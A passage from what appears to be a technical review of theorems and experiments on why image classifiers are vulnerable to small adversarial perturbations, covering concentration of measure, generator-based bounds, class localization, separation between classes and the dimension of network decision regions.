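Real images may lie on a thin surface inside the cube, in which case the peak density is infinite. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid using the peak density by assuming that a generator $g$, such as a neural network that produces pictures, turns a vector $z$ of $k$ independent standard normal values into an image $g(z)$. The values in $z$ are called latent variables, and $k$ is usually far smaller than $d$. The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest case means having a finite Lipschitz constant $L$.

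Any classifier of images also divides up the latent vectors, according to the label of the image that each one produces. If no class has more than half of the probability, the vectors outside a class hold at least half, so by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality nearly every vector in the class is close to one outside it. A step of length $t$ between latent vectors moves the image by at most $Lt$. Adding up the classes, the share of images whose label changes within a distance ε is at least

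$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\varepsilon/L)^2/2}.$$

At ε = $2L$ this is 83%. A latent vector has a typical length of about $\sqrt{k}$. If we scale the images to the same typical length, a change of $2L$ is small when $L$ is much less than $\sqrt{k}$. With $k = 100$ and $L = 1$, the change is a fifth of an image's typical length. The classes have to be closer together when the generator is smoother.

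For two equally likely classes, at least half of the latent vectors are within 0.67 of a vector with a different label, and this distance falls to 0.36 for ten classes and 0.20 for 1,000. The two-class limit is exact if the classifier splits the latent space with a plane through the origin, which is therefore the most robust way to split it. A classifier that divides the latent space like a checkerboard is much less robust.

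In this theorem, the changed image is itself one the generator can produce. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi show that allowing the attacker any change at all can strengthen the result by at most a factor of two. Given any classifier, they build another that replaces an image with the nearest one the generator can produce, then applies the given classifier to that. If an attacker moves a generated image by $r$, the nearest generated image is at most $r$ from the changed one, and so at most $2r$ from the original. Any change that alters the new classifier's output must therefore be at least half as large as the smallest change between generated images that alters the given classifier's output.

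They also prove that different classifiers share adversarial examples. If two classifiers disagree on a fraction τ of the images, and no class is too large, then the fraction of images for which a single change within ε alters both labels is at least the bound above minus 2τ. This fits the finding that changes made for one network often fool another. But the theorem proves only that a shared change exists, whereas the experiments tested changes found using one network alone.

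### What the generator theorem says about real networks

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi trained generators with $k = 100$ on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They estimated how smooth the generators were, then computed a distance within which the label must change for at least a quarter of the generated images. The last two columns give the distances at which attacks changed the labels of a quarter of the images. All distances are fractions of the typical length of an image.

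| Images and classifier | Limit from the theorem | Attack restricted to generated images | Unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The theorem's limit is far too large to explain why these networks are fragile. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network fails at a five-hundredth of the limit and the adversarially trained one at a fiftieth. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image's length is roughly 3, or six times the usual ℓ2 budget, so the theorem allows a far more robust classifier than anyone has trained.

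Most of the looseness probably comes from the smoothness estimate, as Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi suggest. A generator may stretch some directions much more than others, and a single smoothness bound has to allow for the most stretched one. The limit on distances between latent vectors doesn't depend on smoothness, and it is 0.016 of their typical length for both datasets. The networks fail at 0.006 to 0.007 on SVHN, within a factor of three of that limit, and at about 0.003 on CIFAR-10, within a factor of six.

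The theorem also extends to real images if they are close to generated ones. If real and generated images, paired as closely as possible, are τ apart on average, the limit on the mean distance to a label change grows by τ. This larger limit is useful only if τ is small compared with the changes under discussion, and it is hard to believe that a generated photograph usually comes that close to a real one.

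### Forcing a chosen label

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. The sphere and cube theorems don't cover this, because they expand all the other classes together, and the region of a single class may be much smaller than half of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem with the two-step argument that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for small error sets. If the target class has a volume of at least $V_0$, a first expansion of about

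$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

makes its region large enough for concentration to take over. A further expansion by ε then reaches all but a share $U e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ of the source class. If the target holds a tenth of the cube, $\varepsilon_0$ is about 0.86, and if it holds a thousandth, about 1.48.

This extra length doesn't depend on $d$. Suppose the attacker may make the same average change per coordinate in images of every size, so that ε grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. If ε is 2 for a CIFAR-10 image, it is 14 for a photograph with 150,528 values. Forcing one of 1,000 labels then requires a change 74% longer for the small image and 11% longer for the large one. This percentage tends to zero as $d$ grows, but it would stay constant if the ℓ2 budget were fixed.

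They tested this on three sets of images (vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and pictures from ten image generators), each at several resolutions. For the most robust model at each resolution, they recorded the mean squared change needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. The results at the lowest and highest resolutions, converted to ℓ2 lengths and averaged over target classes, are as follows.

| Images | Resolution | Any wrong label | A chosen label | Ratio |
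|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 64 × 64 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 1.95 |
| VegSeed | 400 × 400 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 1.50 |
| Food-30 | 64 × 64 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.89 |
| Food-30 | 400 × 400 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 1.62 |
| ResynthDB | 64 × 64 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 400 × 400 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.98 |

The ratio fell for two of the three datasets, as the theorem predicts, but it was at least 1.5 even with 480,000 input values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also point out that the gap between the two kinds of attack shrinks in every dataset. This is true of the mean squared change, which divides by the number of coordinates, but in ℓ2 length the gap shrank only for VegSeed and grew for the other two. Producing a chosen label takes only a moderately larger change than producing an arbitrary one, but these results are weak evidence that the theorem is the reason.

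The theorem also assumes that $V_0$ stays fixed as $d$ grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that $m$ classes have an average volume of $1/m$ and that an accurate classifier must give each class a reasonable share. But if real images fill only a tiny part of the cube, a classifier can label all of them correctly and still assign almost all the rest of the cube to a single class. If a target's volume shrinks exponentially with $d$, then $\varepsilon_0$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ and the overhead never vanishes.

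The original theorems assume less, since they exclude only a class that fills more than half of the space. Even so, they can hold for a classifier that isn't fragile. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give the example of data that are 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always answers "dog" is right 95% of the time, and no attack can change its answer. The theorems apply only to the cats, which this classifier already misclassifies.

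### How much density a robust class needs

Pal and colleagues assume a robust classifier instead of bounded density, and derive what this implies about the data. For data in a ball of radius 1, they prove that if a classifier is robust to ℓ2 changes of length ε, at least one class must have almost all its probability in a set of volume at most $Ce^{-d\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. They call such a class concentrated, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

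The proof shrinks a region instead of expanding it. The safe inputs of a class are those at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to it. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volumes of two sets to the volume of their sum, removing a layer of thickness ε from any region in the ball leaves at most $(1-\varepsilon)^d$ of the region's volume. For ε = 0.1 and $d = 3{,}072$, this fraction is less than $10^{-140}$.

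This condition is milder than it sounds. A ball of radius 0.9 has the same tiny share of the volume of a ball of radius 1. Pal and colleagues also assume that no allowed change takes an input outside the unit ball, which confines all the data to a ball of radius $1-\varepsilon$. Much of the localization is therefore present before anyone chooses a classifier, and the theorem mainly sharpens the constant $C$.

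Two classes could be localized on the same small set, so localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues show that one exists if each class is localized on its own set and few inputs of any class come within 2ε of another class's set. The classifier extends each label a distance ε beyond its class's set.

In Pal and colleagues' example on the sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a point $P$, with every distance up to 0.1 equally likely. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The density of the first class is infinite at $P$, so the sphere theorem gives no useful bound for it. Pal and colleagues draw the boundary at the edge of the first class, but in 3,072 dimensions a boundary at distance 0.8 from $P$ is much better. Nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from $P$, so this boundary protects almost every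 input of both classes against changes of up to 0.6.

Shafahi and colleagues anticipated the objection that images might lie on a low-dimensional surface. They suggested adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the surface some thickness and makes the peak density finite, though it can still be very large. In the extreme case where a class consists of one image, adding uniform noise of up to eight brightness levels in either direction gives a density of about $16^{3072}$, and the cube theorem then gives no useful bound until ε is about 52, nearly the diameter of the cube. A class of many images would be less extreme, but each direction in which the images hardly vary still multiplies the density by a large factor.

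Higham (2023) concludes in *Can We Rely on AI?* that designers can get around a theorem of this kind only by breaking one of its assumptions, for instance by estimating the intrinsic dimension of the data and reducing it if necessary. The theorem then no longer guarantees that adversarial examples exist, but the classifier could still have them.

### Classifiers that can answer "don't know"

The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues also assume that the classifier labels every point in the cube, even though most points look like static. A classifier that may answer "don't know" could keep its class regions small and far apart. A small change could then no longer turn one label into another, but an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region. If we treat "don't know" as one more class, the theorems apply as before, and nearly every input is within ε of a point where the classifier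 refuses to answer or gives a wrong label.

For some uses, a refusal is much better than a wrong answer, but Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that allowing refusals can at most double the size of the changes a classifier can withstand. Suppose a detector accepts a clean image and labels it correctly, and for every change of length up to ε it either refuses or still gives the correct label. We can turn it into a classifier that never refuses. Given an image that an attacker has moved by up to ε/2, the new classifier searches all points within ε/2 of that image for one the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. The search succeeds because the clean image is among those points. Any point it finds is at most ε from the clean image, so its label is correct.

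The search would take far too long in practice, but the classifier exists, so any theorem that rules out robust classifiers at ε/2 also rules out such detectors at ε. Tramèr used this argument to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which is a good reason to doubt the claims.

### When the true label changes too

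Under the corrupted-instance definition, a perfect classifier has adversarial examples wherever a small change alters the true label, and in high dimensions this can happen at nearly every input. If the true classes are the northern and southern halves of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a change of 0.1 can move almost any point across the equator. Shafahi and colleagues count this as an adversarial example, although the classifier is right both before and after the change.

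The same difficulty affects the generator theorem. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) considers a generator of human faces. Some vectors between the latent vectors of two people produce faces that belong to neither, and a classifier that changes its answer somewhere along the way has not failed. The reviewer concludes that the theorem measures how much the classes overlap in the generator's output and has little to do with networks that fail on real photographs.

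The reviewer adds that a mixture of two latent vectors is even more likely than the originals. This isn't quite right in high dimensions, because the midpoint between two typical vectors is only about 0.7 times as long as they are, and vectors that short are rare. But the objection still holds, because one can instead go from one vector to the other along an arc on which every vector has the same length and is typical.

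The theorems that cover perfect classifiers also cover the true labelling, since it is itself a classifier. Under their premises, nearly every input is therefore within ε of one with a different true label. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi similarly conclude that if people resist small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. Their own limits, with $k = 100$, are loose enough to be consistent with that resistance.

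Researchers choose the perturbation budgets for benchmarks to be small enough that an image's true label stays the same. If they have chosen well, the true labelling is itself a robust classifier at those budgets, so real images can't satisfy the premises of a theorem that rules out robust classifiers there. Something else must then explain why trained networks fail at those budgets.

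## Whether real images meet the assumptions of the theorems

The theorems about error sets and about perfect classifiers assume that images are spread fairly evenly over a high-dimensional space. If they are, nearly every image has some small change that causes an error, and the more pixels the images have, the smaller the change needed per pixel. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, but researchers have tested the assumption on samples and found that real images are far from meeting it.

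### Enlarging a digit

Shafahi and colleagues first imagine replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a $b \times b$ block of copies. This multiplies the input dimension by $b^2$ and the ℓ2 distance between any two digits by $b$. They prove that the limit on robustness also grows by a factor of $b$. If every classifier of the original digits has an adversarial example within ε for some share of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has one within $b\varepsilon$ for at least the same share, and the converse also holds.

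To see why, we can turn a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other. We can use a classifier for large digits to label a small digit by enlarging the digit first, which turns a change of length $\varepsilon$ into one of length $b\varepsilon$. We can use a classifier for small digits to label a large digit by averaging each block first. The averaging shrinks a change of length $b\varepsilon$ to at most $\varepsilon$, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The best classifier can therefore withstand the same change per pixel at every size.

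Ordinary training didn't produce classifiers like this. Enlarging the digits made the network easier to fool, even though it raised the theorem's limit on robustness. After adversarial training, each doubling of the width and height doubled the length of the change needed to fool the network, which is the rate at which the theorem predicts the limit will grow. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were operating near the limit, but a network with half the attainable robustness would show the same doubling if it responded only to the average of each block of pixels.

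They also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136 input values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Their explanation is that photographs are more complex. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, so a class of digits fills less of the cube and has a higher peak density. The comparison shows that dimension alone doesn't determine robustness. It is weaker evidence that the limit on robustness is itself lower for CIFAR-10, because it compares trained networks, and networks also classify photographs less accurately without any attack.

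### Estimating concentration from a sample

Testing the theorems about error sets requires knowing the least an error set can grow when it expands by the perturbation budget, ε. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimate this from samples in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They look for the set with the fewest images within ε of it, among all sets that hold at least a given share of the images.

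The search for an error set has to be restricted to simple shapes. Otherwise one could draw a tiny region around each of 5% of the sampled images. Expanding these regions would reach almost no other sampled image, whatever the distribution, because the sample is sparse. The regions would also contain almost no new images. For ℓ∞ changes, Mahloujifar and colleagues cover dense clusters of images with boxes and treat everything outside the boxes as the error set. For ℓ2 changes, they use a union of balls. They choose the set on one part of the data and measure it on another. They also prove that the best set of this kind approaches the true optimum if the number of shapes and the sample grow together, though their algorithm may not find the best set.

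Any set the search finds gives an upper limit on how concentrated images are, since a better search could only lower that limit by finding a set that grows less. The method can therefore refute an explanation based on concentration but can't confirm one.

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that held 14.2% of the test images and grew to 29.2%. Attacks raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 12.7% to 53.0%, so concentration could account for at most about half of the network's failures under attack. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the best set grew from 1.35% to 8.3%, while the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' network rose from 1.2% to 10.7%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that this network was close to the limit.

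A better search overturned that conclusion. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces, the sets of points with $w \cdot x + b \le 0$. The ℓ∞ distance from any other point to a half-space is

$$\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\sum_i |w_i|},$$

so a half-space grows slowly if the images vary a lot along $w$ while the absolute weights have a small sum. They started from the directions in which the images vary most and raised the weights to various powers, which can shift the emphasis onto fewer pixels.

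They checked the method on 784-dimensional Gaussian data, for which the answer is known. When a set holding half of the probability expands by one standard deviation in every coordinate, it must grow to at least 84.13%, and their half-space grew to 84.18%. The earlier method found no set that left any points out. On images, the two searches gave these results:

| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Best set from boxes | Best half-space |
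|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% grows to 7.2% | 1.3% grows to 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.1% grows to 17.5% | 5.2% grows to 8.0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.8% grows to 10.2% | 5.2% grows to 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% grows to 18.1% | 5.2% grows to 6.3% |

So a classifier could mislabel 5% of CIFAR-10 images and still have no error within 8/255 of about 94% of all the images. This is strong evidence that concentration of measure doesn't explain why networks are fragile on these datasets, because Prescott and colleagues measured the growth on images they hadn't used in the search, and a better search could only strengthen the result.

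### Errors a network would plausibly make

The half-space result concerns a classifier that is wrong on every image beyond a certain point in one direction and right on all others. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) argues that no learning method would produce such a classifier. In its example, two classes form two Gaussian clouds, and the error set that grows least is a half-space at the end of one cloud farthest from the other. The points there are the easiest to classify, whereas real classifiers make their errors near the boundary between the classes.

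To rule out such sets, Zhang and Evans used labels that many people had given to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's uncertainty score adds the share of people who rejected its official label to the share who chose the most popular alternative, so it runs from 0 to 2. Over 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that robust networks misclassify have a higher average, between 0.17 and 0.23, so they considered only error sets with an average of at least 0.17.

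For classifiers with an error rate of at least 8%, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, and the best in Bunzel's comparison has since reached 75%, with a slightly lower error rate. The true limit may well be higher than 82%, because some set of equally ambiguous images may grow less than the one used for the estimate. That set was the best a heuristic search found among unions of cubes, and box-shaped sets had badly overstated the growth before.

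The uncertainty scores may also help slightly in deciding when a network should answer "don't know". When Zhang and Evans let one robust network skip the most ambiguous 2% of images, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, almost the largest gain possible from skipping that many images.

### How far apart the classes are

These estimates use the error-region definition, under which a change that alters the true label isn't a failure, so we can't use them to determine whether images of different classes lie within the budget of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this directly by finding the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image of another class. One of the four, Restricted ImageNet, uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

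| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Budget they considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in some colour value. Even in SVHN, the smallest distance between classes is three times the budget. These figures leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. The CIFAR-10 classes are much closer together than the MNIST classes, which fits Shafahi and colleagues' view that CIFAR-10 has a lower limit.

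If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is always right and withstands any change smaller than $r$. Such a change leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. Yang and colleagues also write this classifier as a comparison of scores. Each score is the input's distance to a class divided by $r$, so its Lipschitz constant is at most $1/r$. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is about 27 brightness levels, over three times the usual limit on the size of a change.

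However, this classifier needs to know every image that belongs to each class, including those outside the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sample can't rule out closer pairs, though such pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. A more serious problem is that images can be far from other classes simply because they are far from everything. If no two images in a collection were within $2r$ of each other, the classes would be separated even if the labels were random. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to any sampled image of its own class, in which case the nearest-image rule misclassifies it. So separation shows that a robust classifier of these images exists, but is little evidence that anyone can learn it from the data.

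*OCCAM* (2024) reports that the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet are also separated, but in the feature spaces of trained networks. This separation is less relevant to attacks, because a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in the features.

### How little space a class fills

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, with almost all its probability in a set of exponentially small volume. If the classes are equally common, every class must be localized, but less strictly, because a classifier that fails on a share $\delta$ of all inputs could fail on a share $K\delta$ of one of the $K$ classes. With ten classes, the result therefore constrains every class only if robust accuracy is above 90%, which no CIFAR-10 network has reached for perturbations of size 8/255.

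Strong localization, as Pal and colleagues define it, also requires that few inputs of one class lie within 2ε of another class's region, and this is enough for a robust classifier to exist. The regions may still cross. In one of their examples, the first coordinate is almost exactly 0 in class A, the second is almost exactly 0 in class B, and all other coordinates in both classes range from −1 to 1. An input of class A is within 2ε of class B's region only if its second coordinate is within about 2ε of 0, which happens with a probability of about 2ε. For ε = 0.01, a classifier can therefore be robust on about 98% of inputs in any number of dimensions.

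Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localized, because people recognise them reliably despite small changes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure it on the three datasets described earlier: VegSeed (4,500 images in 15 classes), Food-30 (15,000 in 30) and ResynthDB (17,411 in ten). They rotated the axes to match the main directions of variation within a class, drew the smallest box containing all its images, and computed

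$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{d}.$$

The volume is then $e^{-\lambda d}$, and a typical side of the box has length $e^{-\lambda}$. The table gives the average over classes, with the value for a box around the whole dataset in brackets.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 (0.43) | 1.34 (0.90) | 1.82 (1.35) | 2.91 (2.31) |
| Food-30 | 0.82 (0.65) | 1.17 (0.96) | 1.53 (1.26) | 2.27 (1.86) |
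| ResynthDB | 1.28 (1.17) | 1.66 (1.53) | 2.02 (1.87) | 2.70 (2.46) |

For VegSeed, a typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05 as the resolution rises. Most of this shrinkage occurs across the dataset as a whole, not just within single classes, so it reflects what all the pictures have in common. Neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, as they do in enlarged digits, which makes the box thin in most directions.

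These values leave the cube theorem with nothing to say. A class that fits in a box of volume $e^{-\lambda d}$ has a peak density of at least $e^{\lambda d}$. If γ is the mean squared change per input value, then $\varepsilon^2 = \gamma d$, and the bound on the safe share of the class is at least

$$\frac{e^{d(\lambda - \pi\gamma)}}{2\pi\sqrt{\gamma d}}.$$

For large $d$, this is below 1 only if γ exceeds about $\lambda/\pi$. The smallest λ for any class is 0.66, for photographs of pizza at 32 × 32, so γ must be at least 0.21. Two images of random static differ by about 0.17 on this measure. The theorem therefore guarantees adversarial examples only for changes large enough to replace the picture altogether, but the attacks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran mostly needed a γ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$.

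### Doubts about the volume estimate

The growth of λ with resolution is less certain than the size of λ. A box has a positive volume only if the class has more images than dimensions. At 96 × 96 there are 27,648 dimensions, but VegSeed has only 300 images per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed the originals until each class had at least 30,000 images. They acknowledge that this is a numerical device and doesn't reproduce the true distribution.

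When there are barely more images than dimensions, the images vary very little in some directions by chance, which makes the box too thin. If the 30,000 images were independent and varied equally in all directions, a standard result about random matrices suggests that this effect would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 × 96 and 0.03 at 32 × 32. But a hundred altered copies of the same photograph are far from independent, so the real effect could be much larger, and some of the rise from 0.80 to 2.91 probably comes from the method.

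The box, by contrast, overstates the size of the set that the sampled images occupy, because it includes corners where there are no images. For comparison, evenly distributed static would fill a box with a volume above 1 and have a negative λ. It seems safe to conclude that classes of images are localized, but not that they become more localized at the measured rate.

We also can't treat λ as the size of a change that a classifier could withstand. In Pal and colleagues' theorem, the exponent equals the budget only when the data are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, whereas the box lies in a cube whose diameter is $\sqrt{d}$. Strong localization also requires distance between classes, which the box doesn't measure and which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider too hard to assess for real images.

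### What happens as the resolution rises

If localization protected networks in practice, networks should resist attacks well at high resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by training 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four defence options (none, adversarial training, JPEG compression or a denoiser), the three datasets and four resolutions (64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels). All the images came from larger originals, so the content was the same at each size. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change an attack needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

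One of the designs trains only a small classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image model. Without a defence, its figure on VegSeed fell tenfold, from $1.74 \times 10^{-6}$ at 64 × 64 to $1.73 \times 10^{-7}$ at 400 × 400. The figure for the most robust network at each resolution fell about 15-fold on VegSeed, sixfold on Food-30 and over 20-fold on ResynthDB. On Food-30, the figure fell for every combination of design and defence, by factors of 5 to 28.

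Whether this counts as growing vulnerability depends on how the change is measured. The mean squared change falls tenfold, but the number of input values rises 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000, so the ℓ2 length of the change nearly doubles, from 0.15 to 0.29. If the extra pixels were copies of existing ones, the mean squared change needed to fool the best classifier would be the same at every image size. If images filled the cube evenly, the theorem's limit on the ℓ2 length would stay the same, and the mean squared change would drop 39-fold. Most of the networks on Food-30 fall between these two cases. On ResynthDB, several drop by more than 39-fold, including an undefended ResNet-50 that drops 130-fold.

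The results for the CLIP-based model are harder to interpret because it resizes every image to 224 × 224 before the network sees it. The network's input dimension therefore stays the same, and only the number of values the attacker controls changes. At 64 × 64, the attacker can produce only coarse patterns, which span about a twelfth of the resized image's dimensions. Under Fawzi and colleagues' rule for random subspaces, such an attacker needs a change about 3.5 times as long as one who can change every dimension. So part of the drop may come from the attacker controlling more dimensions, rather than from the network being weaker. The changes are also tiny, about a third of a brightness level per value at 64 × 64 and a tenth at 400 × 400. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase most of the change unless it was concentrated in a few pixels.

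Forcing a chosen label also took less change per pixel at higher resolution. Averaged over target classes, the mean squared change fell 26-fold on VegSeed, about 8-fold on Food-30 and 19-fold on ResynthDB. At 400 × 400 pixels, the hardest target class needed a change only 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as the change that worked when any wrong label would do. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found no pair of classes for which the attack was practically impossible.

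### Fragility without the assumptions

According to the theorems, vulnerability grows with dimension if images are spread evenly. Images aren't spread evenly, but vulnerability per pixel grows with dimension anyway. Because the theorems' premise fails, this growth neither contradicts them nor supports their explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of images or the design of neural networks.

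Half of the argument about enlarged digits also works for real photographs. If small images are block averages of large ones, we can label a large photograph by shrinking it and passing it to a classifier for small images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combined classifier withstands at least as large a change per pixel as the small one does. The best attainable robustness per pixel therefore can't fall as the resolution rises, provided we accept the small classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

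On VegSeed, the most robust network at 64 × 64 withstood changes of about 6.6 brightness levels per value before attacks succeeded on 90% of images, while the most robust at 400 × 400 withstood only 1.7. Shrinking the large photographs to 64 × 64 first would have given roughly four times the robustness per pixel. The low-resolution networks were typically less accurate on unaltered images, so the extra detail is useful, but the networks that learned to use it were easier to fool. That loss of robustness must have come from how the networks were designed and trained, because geometry didn't make it inevitable.

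## How much of input space a trained network assigns to each class

Photographs of a class fill almost none of the cube of possible images, but a classifier also has to label everything else in the cube. Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples come from how networks label these other images. Their hypothesis doesn't require the data to be spread out. If the region a network assigns to "cat" extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog should be close to it.

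The set of all images to which the network gives the label "cat" with a probability above 90% is called its perceptual manifold for cats. The name is loose, because a manifold is a smooth surface of some fixed dimension and this set need not be one.

### Sampling the region and counting its dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues started each sample from an image of uniform random static. They changed the pixel values in the direction that raised the log-probability of the class fastest, clipped any value that left the range from 0 to 1, and repeated this until the class's probability passed 90%. They used up to a million samples per class and estimated the dimension in two ways.

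The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of the samples along their $d$ principal directions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If the samples vary in three directions with variances 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is $6^2/(16+1+1) = 2$. It is less than 3 because one variance is larger than the other two. Equal variances in all $d$ directions would give a ratio of $d$.

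The two-nearest-neighbours estimate of dimension compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In $k$ dimensions, the second distance exceeds the first by more than 10% with probability $1.1^{-k}$, which is 15% for $k = 20$ and about 2 in $10^{21}$ for $k = 500$. The estimate is the $k$ that best fits the observed distances. It is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with $k$, so the large values below are lower bounds.

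| Network | Participation ratio, network's region | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest neighbours, network's region | Nearest neighbours, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network ($d$ = 3,072) | about 3,000 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" ($d$ = 3,072) | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms ($d$ = 150,528) | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
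| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet ($d$ = 150,528) | over 130,000 | about 20 | not estimated | not estimated |

The standard CIFAR-10 network and the ResNet-50 both have a robust accuracy of 0%. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so the region for a prompt consists of the images whose similarity to it is at least 0.6. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues used a meaningless string of letters as a prompt, and its region had about the same dimension as the regions for prompts describing real scenes. The images sampled from the CLIP regions all look like static.

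Photographs typically have a CLIP score of only about 0.3 against a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. A threshold of 0.6 therefore excludes most photographs of cats. This makes the comparison with photographs awkward, because the two sets whose dimensions are being compared hardly overlap.

### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a $k$-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point in the cube. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

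$$\frac{d-k}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{k}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The 6 arises because the difference between two independent uniform values has a variance of $1/6$. The ellipsoid has no width in $d-k$ directions, so a point has to cover its whole distance from the centre in those directions, which gives the first term. In the other $k$ directions, the point is about $\sqrt{k/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid reaches out to about $R$.

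With semi-axes drawn evenly between 6 and 30, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for small $k$ to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives a squared distance of about 11 at full dimension, since $R$ is then about 19.3 and $\sqrt{3072/6}$ is 22.6. The distance is therefore about 7 by their reported value and 3.3 by the formula. Both exceed 1.74, the largest ℓ2 length that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows, so the model doesn't produce adversarial examples within that budget.

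In this model, the size of the region matters as much as its dimension. A ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions would be at a squared distance of about 470, nearly as far away as a low-dimensional ellipsoid. The full-dimensional ellipsoid gets close to every point because its volume is more than $10^{250}$ times that of the cube. A network's real region has to fit inside the cube. Salvatore and colleagues chose the semi-axes to match their estimate of the standard network's region, but that estimate also treats the region as an ellipsoid.

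### Eighteen networks compared

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions, and that those regions are farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The networks' robust accuracies ranged from 0% to over 70%.

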